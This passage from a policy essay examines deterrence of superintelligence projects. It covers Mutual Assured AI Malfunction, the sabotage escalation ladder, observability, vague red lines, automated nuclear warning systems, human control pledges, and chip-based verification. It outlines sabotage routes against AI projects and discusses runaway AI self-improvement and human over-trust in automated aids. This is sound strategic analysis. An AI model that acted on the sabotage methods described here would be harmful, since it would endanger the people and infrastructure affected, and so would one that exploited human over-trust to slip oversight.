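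| Keep people in control of nuclear weapons | Whether rivals do the same | Nothing, because the promise always applies | Yes, until somebody launches |
| Limit AI training | Rivals' chips and what they are computing | A breach, if the limit is conditional | Usually, by restoring or lifting the limit |

### A threat to sabotage superintelligence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that great powers will stop one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without provoking its own destruction. In their view, rivals would want to disable such a project whether or not its owner kept control of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations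 between the AI powers and recommend steps to make it more stable.

"Superintelligence Strategy" focuses mainly on deterring an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year.

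The threatened response would escalate in stages. A state would begin by spying on the project and could then sabotage it covertly, for instance by using insiders or hackers to corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. The next stages are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes on the data centre itself, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary. The final stage is threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

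The lower steps can fail as signals. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are so unpredictable that a developer may not realise someone has attacked one. That makes covert sabotage less likely to start a war, but a developer who blames bad luck doesn't learn that it has crossed a line. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that a general risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who was responsible. They also argue that early attacks can show a rival where the line is, but this works only if the rival recognises them as attacks.

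RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and the saboteur is defending itself. In a security dilemma, both sides can sincerely claim to be defending themselves.

### Seeing the line in time

The threat depends on knowing how far a rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how the United States might mistake China's stockpiling of chips for a surge towards superintelligence when China was preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States could also miss a new model design that needed few chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American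 officials said it surprised them.

Better spying would help, but intelligence that shows how advanced a project is may also help a rival copy it, and the victim can't easily tell which purpose the spies had. Each side also has good reason to make its own progress look slower than it is, since rivals are less likely to sabotage a project that seems harmless.

More observers also mean more chances of a mistake. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. If five rivals are watching a harmless project, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is dangerous, the chance that at least one of them will sabotage it is 41%.

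AI Frontiers also warns of a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. This seems less likely than in the nuclear case, because a first strike on missiles can weaken the other side's retaliation, while wrecking a data centre leaves its owner's hackers and missiles intact. The attacker gains time in the race, but its own project is no safer from attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that a government might attack on bad intelligence even if nobody had proposed a doctrine. But a public promise to sabotage dangerous projects could make such an attack more likely. A leader who has made that promise will find it harder to ignore an ambiguous report, because doing nothing will look like backing down.

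Even perfect intelligence about a rival's AI project might not show exactly when it had crossed the threshold for an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI's contribution to research will grow smoothly, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and they often find ways to make it more capable after training. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this from outside the project.

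Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat it is using to get them. A state could avoid this problem by threatening facilities it can already see, such as ordinary data centres, but the projects there may be harmless.

Estimates differ on how long a state would have to act. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks an intelligence recursion could finish within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, a rival would have to attack before the recursion began, when the evidence would be weakest.

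### Would sabotage be enough to deter?

Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that gives up its project loses much the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged. A state threatened with sabotage might therefore go ahead and hope the sabotage fails. For example, if success is worth 100 to the state, the project costs 10, and failed sabotage does no damage, the state does better to go ahead unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of working.

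MIRI doubts sabotage is that reliable. Developers track training closely and can restart from an earlier copy of a damaged model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI's essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed development but did not stop it.

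A state could make up for unreliable sabotage by threatening wider damage. If an attack did another 30 units of harm whether or not it stopped the project, the chance of success needed to deter the project would fall from 90% to 60%. But this replaces a threat to stop the project with a threat to punish the country, and MIRI considers threats of punishment more likely to get out of control.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Protecting a project takes money and time that the state could have spent on research, and the risk of attack might push it towards safer methods. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but a weaker defence of the original claim that no state would dare to try.

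Some critics doubt that superintelligence would be worth fighting over. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of technologists' hype about military AI. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would sabotage American AI and delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. He treats the steps as largely independent, although he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back.

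Washington could try to create that expectation. Delaney suggests that a government that prefers racing to MAIM could commit itself to severe retaliation against sabotage. If China saw this commitment before making any threat, it might hold back. But if China had already bound itself to stop any American bid for superintelligence, the two governments would be like drivers who had both thrown out their steering wheels. Threats of punishment are also hard to make credible against small or deniable attacks, according to contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

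### A fixed line or a vague one

As Wildeford observes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, mutual assured destruction has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, while MAIM has none as distinct. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can do without one. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has seemed eager to test that threshold. Delaney similarly argues that NATO can deter Russian aircraft near its territory without announcing exactly what would make it shoot.

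Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a red line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. They want governments to start with some ambiguity and reduce it by talking.

Whether a vague threat deters better than a precise one depends on how severe the punishment is. Suppose a state gains 1 for each step of progress its AI project makes, up to a maximum of 60 steps. Its rival can announce that it will sabotage the project if it passes step 50. Or the rival can leave the trigger vague, so that the state thinks every point between steps 30 and 70 is equally likely.

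| Cost of sabotage to the state | Fixed line at step 50 | Vague line between steps 30 and 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Stops at step 50 | Stops at step 30 |
| 20 | Stops at step 50 | Goes to step 60, with a 75% risk of sabotage |

If the state would lose 60 from sabotage, it stops earlier under the vague line than under the fixed one, because every step past 30 adds more to its expected losses than to its gains. If it would lose only 20, each extra step is worth the risk, and it keeps going until its rival probably attacks. The fixed line deters it in both cases. So if MIRI is right that sabotage mostly causes delay, a vague line would lead to the attacks it is meant to prevent.

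A fixed line works here only because both sides can tell when a state reaches step 50. If they measure progress differently, a state may stop at what it thinks is step 48 while its rival counts 52. The rival then has to attack or retreat from a public promise. With a vague line, it could quietly decide that nobody had crossed it. That discretion protects against a false alarm, but it also lets the rival back out of its threat, and Schelling wanted threateners to remove that option.

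MIRI recommends moving the line to something easier to observe, such as making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. A rival could then see a breach early and have more time to respond. But as with Schelling's visible triggers, an earlier line covers more harmless projects, and MIRI accepts that this would delay some of AI's other benefits.

### Automating the response to an attack

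A state that fears it won't have time to respond may let machines make more of its decisions. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how this could make nuclear war more likely. Simulated training data or false data from an enemy could cause errors in a warning system. If AI also speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing before they can make a considered decision, which would tempt them to launch on warning or give subordinates authority to launch.

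AI could also increase the fear of a first strike without controlling any weapon. Drones and sensor networks might track mobile missile launchers or submarines, so their owner could no longer count on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack (a second strike).

But Horowitz thinks many of these arguments assume that governments will behave foolishly. Armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control, and leaders dislike limiting their own options. A good algorithm might recognise a missile launch sooner and give a president more time to think. Finding a mobile launcher doesn't guarantee destroying it, since the launcher can move before a missile arrives.

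Horowitz tries to reconcile the two views by looking at how trust in a technology changes. At first, people tend to trust it too much. After disappointments or accidents, they may trust it too little, even as it improves. With more experience, their expectations come closer to what it can do. He considers the first stage the most dangerous, because people who trust a machine too much stop looking for its mistakes. In one experiment he cites, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

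Keeping a person in charge of a system gives less protection against false alarms if that person trusts the algorithm too much. Suppose an algorithm mistakes one harmless event in 1,000 for an attack, and an officer who checks its work catches nine out of ten of these mistakes. The system then gives a false warning for one harmless event in 10,000. If the officer trusts the algorithm so much that he catches only one mistake in ten, the system gives a false warning for nine in 10,000, even though his authority hasn't changed.

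Trusting an algorithm too little is also risky, because officers might ignore a good algorithm that correctly identified a warning as false and so lose the benefit of a second opinion.

Horowitz's main prediction is that states confident in their second-strike capability will be less willing to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces. This fits Schelling's case for forces that can survive an attack. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate than the United States. Autocrats might also be tempted, because a disloyal officer might refuse an order that a machine would carry out.

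Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to test these ideas, since armed forces have only begun to use modern AI in this area. If the ideas are right, the states most drawn to automatic retaliation would often be those with the smallest and most exposed forces. False alarms would be especially dangerous in these states, because they would have the strongest reason to act on them quickly. A rival that used AI to track their missiles might push them further towards automation.

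### Promises to keep people in control

Horowitz lists France, China, Britain and the United States among the states that have said they will not put AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States submitted a joint paper on responsible nuclear practices to a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

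These promises vary in scope. The 2022 American Nuclear Posture Review said that a person would remain involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions. A promise that covers only the final order would allow an algorithm to decide what the president sees. A false report of an attack, presented with confidence, could then lead the president to start a nuclear war, even though a person gave the order.

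The promises bind governments only loosely. A leader faces audience costs for breaking a promise only if somebody finds out, and Horowitz notes that outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a system is. A later government could also change the policy. A state that never wanted an automatic launch system gives up little by promising not to build one. Horowitz expects states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear first strike to be less willing to agree, so the states readiest to promise may be those least tempted to build such a system.

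Binding limits may still reduce one kind of miscalculation. In Schwartz and Horowitz's first survey, British citizens thought an automated system more likely to launch by accident than one under Putin's control. A believable promise of human control could ease that fear. A state that made this promise would lose any extra credibility that automation adds to its nuclear threats, but if its forces already deter attack, the benefit outweighs the loss.

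Accidents involving conventional weapons need a different kind of agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 to prevent naval encounters from escalating through misunderstanding. Horowitz thinks it reduced the risk slightly, and proposes a similar agreement under which governments would notify each other about the autonomous systems they had deployed and share information about them. This would help because a government has trouble proving that a software failure was an accident. If it had warned its rival about a drone's limits before the drone malfunctioned, its explanation would be easier to believe. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime.

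Governments have begun with looser commitments. Sixty countries, for example, have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Such measures leave governments free to change course, but they can also help governments learn more about each other. The main obstacle is that details that reassure a rival about safety may also help it build better weapons.

### Limits that a rival can check

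A limit on AI development would have to rest on something inspectors can measure. Nuclear inspectors once had to distinguish a Soviet missile banned by treaty from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how they did this with equipment that measured neutrons from the warheads. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for AI. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet give results that experts on both sides would accept as proof of what the model might do.

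Chips are easier to check than models. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking each advanced chip much as governments track enriched uranium. A chip could estimate its location by measuring signal delays, and tamper-evident cameras could show that the declared chips were still in a data centre. Satellites could help find undeclared data centres. These measures can show where the computing power is, but not what a country is using it for.

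Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine the code on site and report only whether it complied with the agreement. They call this idea speculative. A human inspector might learn valuable secrets, whereas the AI could in principle keep them confidential. Both governments would have to trust the AI, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think limits on AI itself would require inspections too intrusive for states to accept, because its civilian and military uses are closely connected. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance through distinct hardware or a watermark that others can verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to profitable markets. This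 would ease a security dilemma in the way Jervis described. But a commercial laboratory could still begin an intelligence recursion without building anything that counted as a military system.

States can also limit themselves by staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to bury data centres or harden them against attack, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles. They estimate that an underground data centre can take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. If an ordinary one takes two years, a rival would have six to ten years to notice the change. An exposed data centre is therefore a fairly good signal of restraint, unless its owner can train models across many scattered sites.

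Delaney considers a stronger promise, in which the United States would give its AI systems a rule that they must not help overthrow a foreign government and must block any attempt to build an AI without the same rule. If this worked, it could bind the United States even after it had overtaken every rival, which an ordinary treaty could not. But China would need a way to verify the rule, and Delaney thinks Washington may not want to bind itself so tightly. If an AI enforced the rule against its own developers, any error in the rule would also be very hard to correct.

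A conditional limit would be easier to leave. Each side would hold back only as long as the other did, so neither would have to keep a promise that its rival had broken. But a false accusation would also end the agreement. Suppose inspectors check once a month and wrongly report a breach 1% of the time. If one report ends the limit, it has a 45% chance of collapsing within five years even if nobody cheats.

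Requiring reports in two consecutive months would reduce that risk to about 0.6% if the errors are unrelated. It would also slow the response to real cheating. If each check catches a real breach 90% of the time, the chance of responding within two months falls from 99% to 81%. A slower response may be acceptable if an intelligence recursion takes a year, but not if it takes two weeks.

The penalty can also be reversible. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new digital authorisation. They intend this mainly as a defence against smuggling, but two rivals could in principle require authorisations from both governments for their largest clusters. A government that wrongly suspected a breach could withhold its authorisation, then restore it once inspectors had found no breach. The chips would lose some working time, whereas a missile strike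 would destroy them. However, each government could also threaten to withhold authorisation as a form of blackmail.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also emphasise resilience, arguing that the United States should make its AI industry better able to withstand attack. A rival has less reason to strike an industry that would soon recover, and a country can build resilience without correctly judging how close its rivals are to superintelligence.

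This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. If a state hardened its project while refusing inspections, Hendrycks and Khoja would take that as confirmation of hostile intentions. A government could reduce the conflict by protecting the AI services that its hospitals and banks rely on while leaving its largest training centres exposed. It would then have to convince its rival that the protected computers could not be combined to train a more dangerous system.
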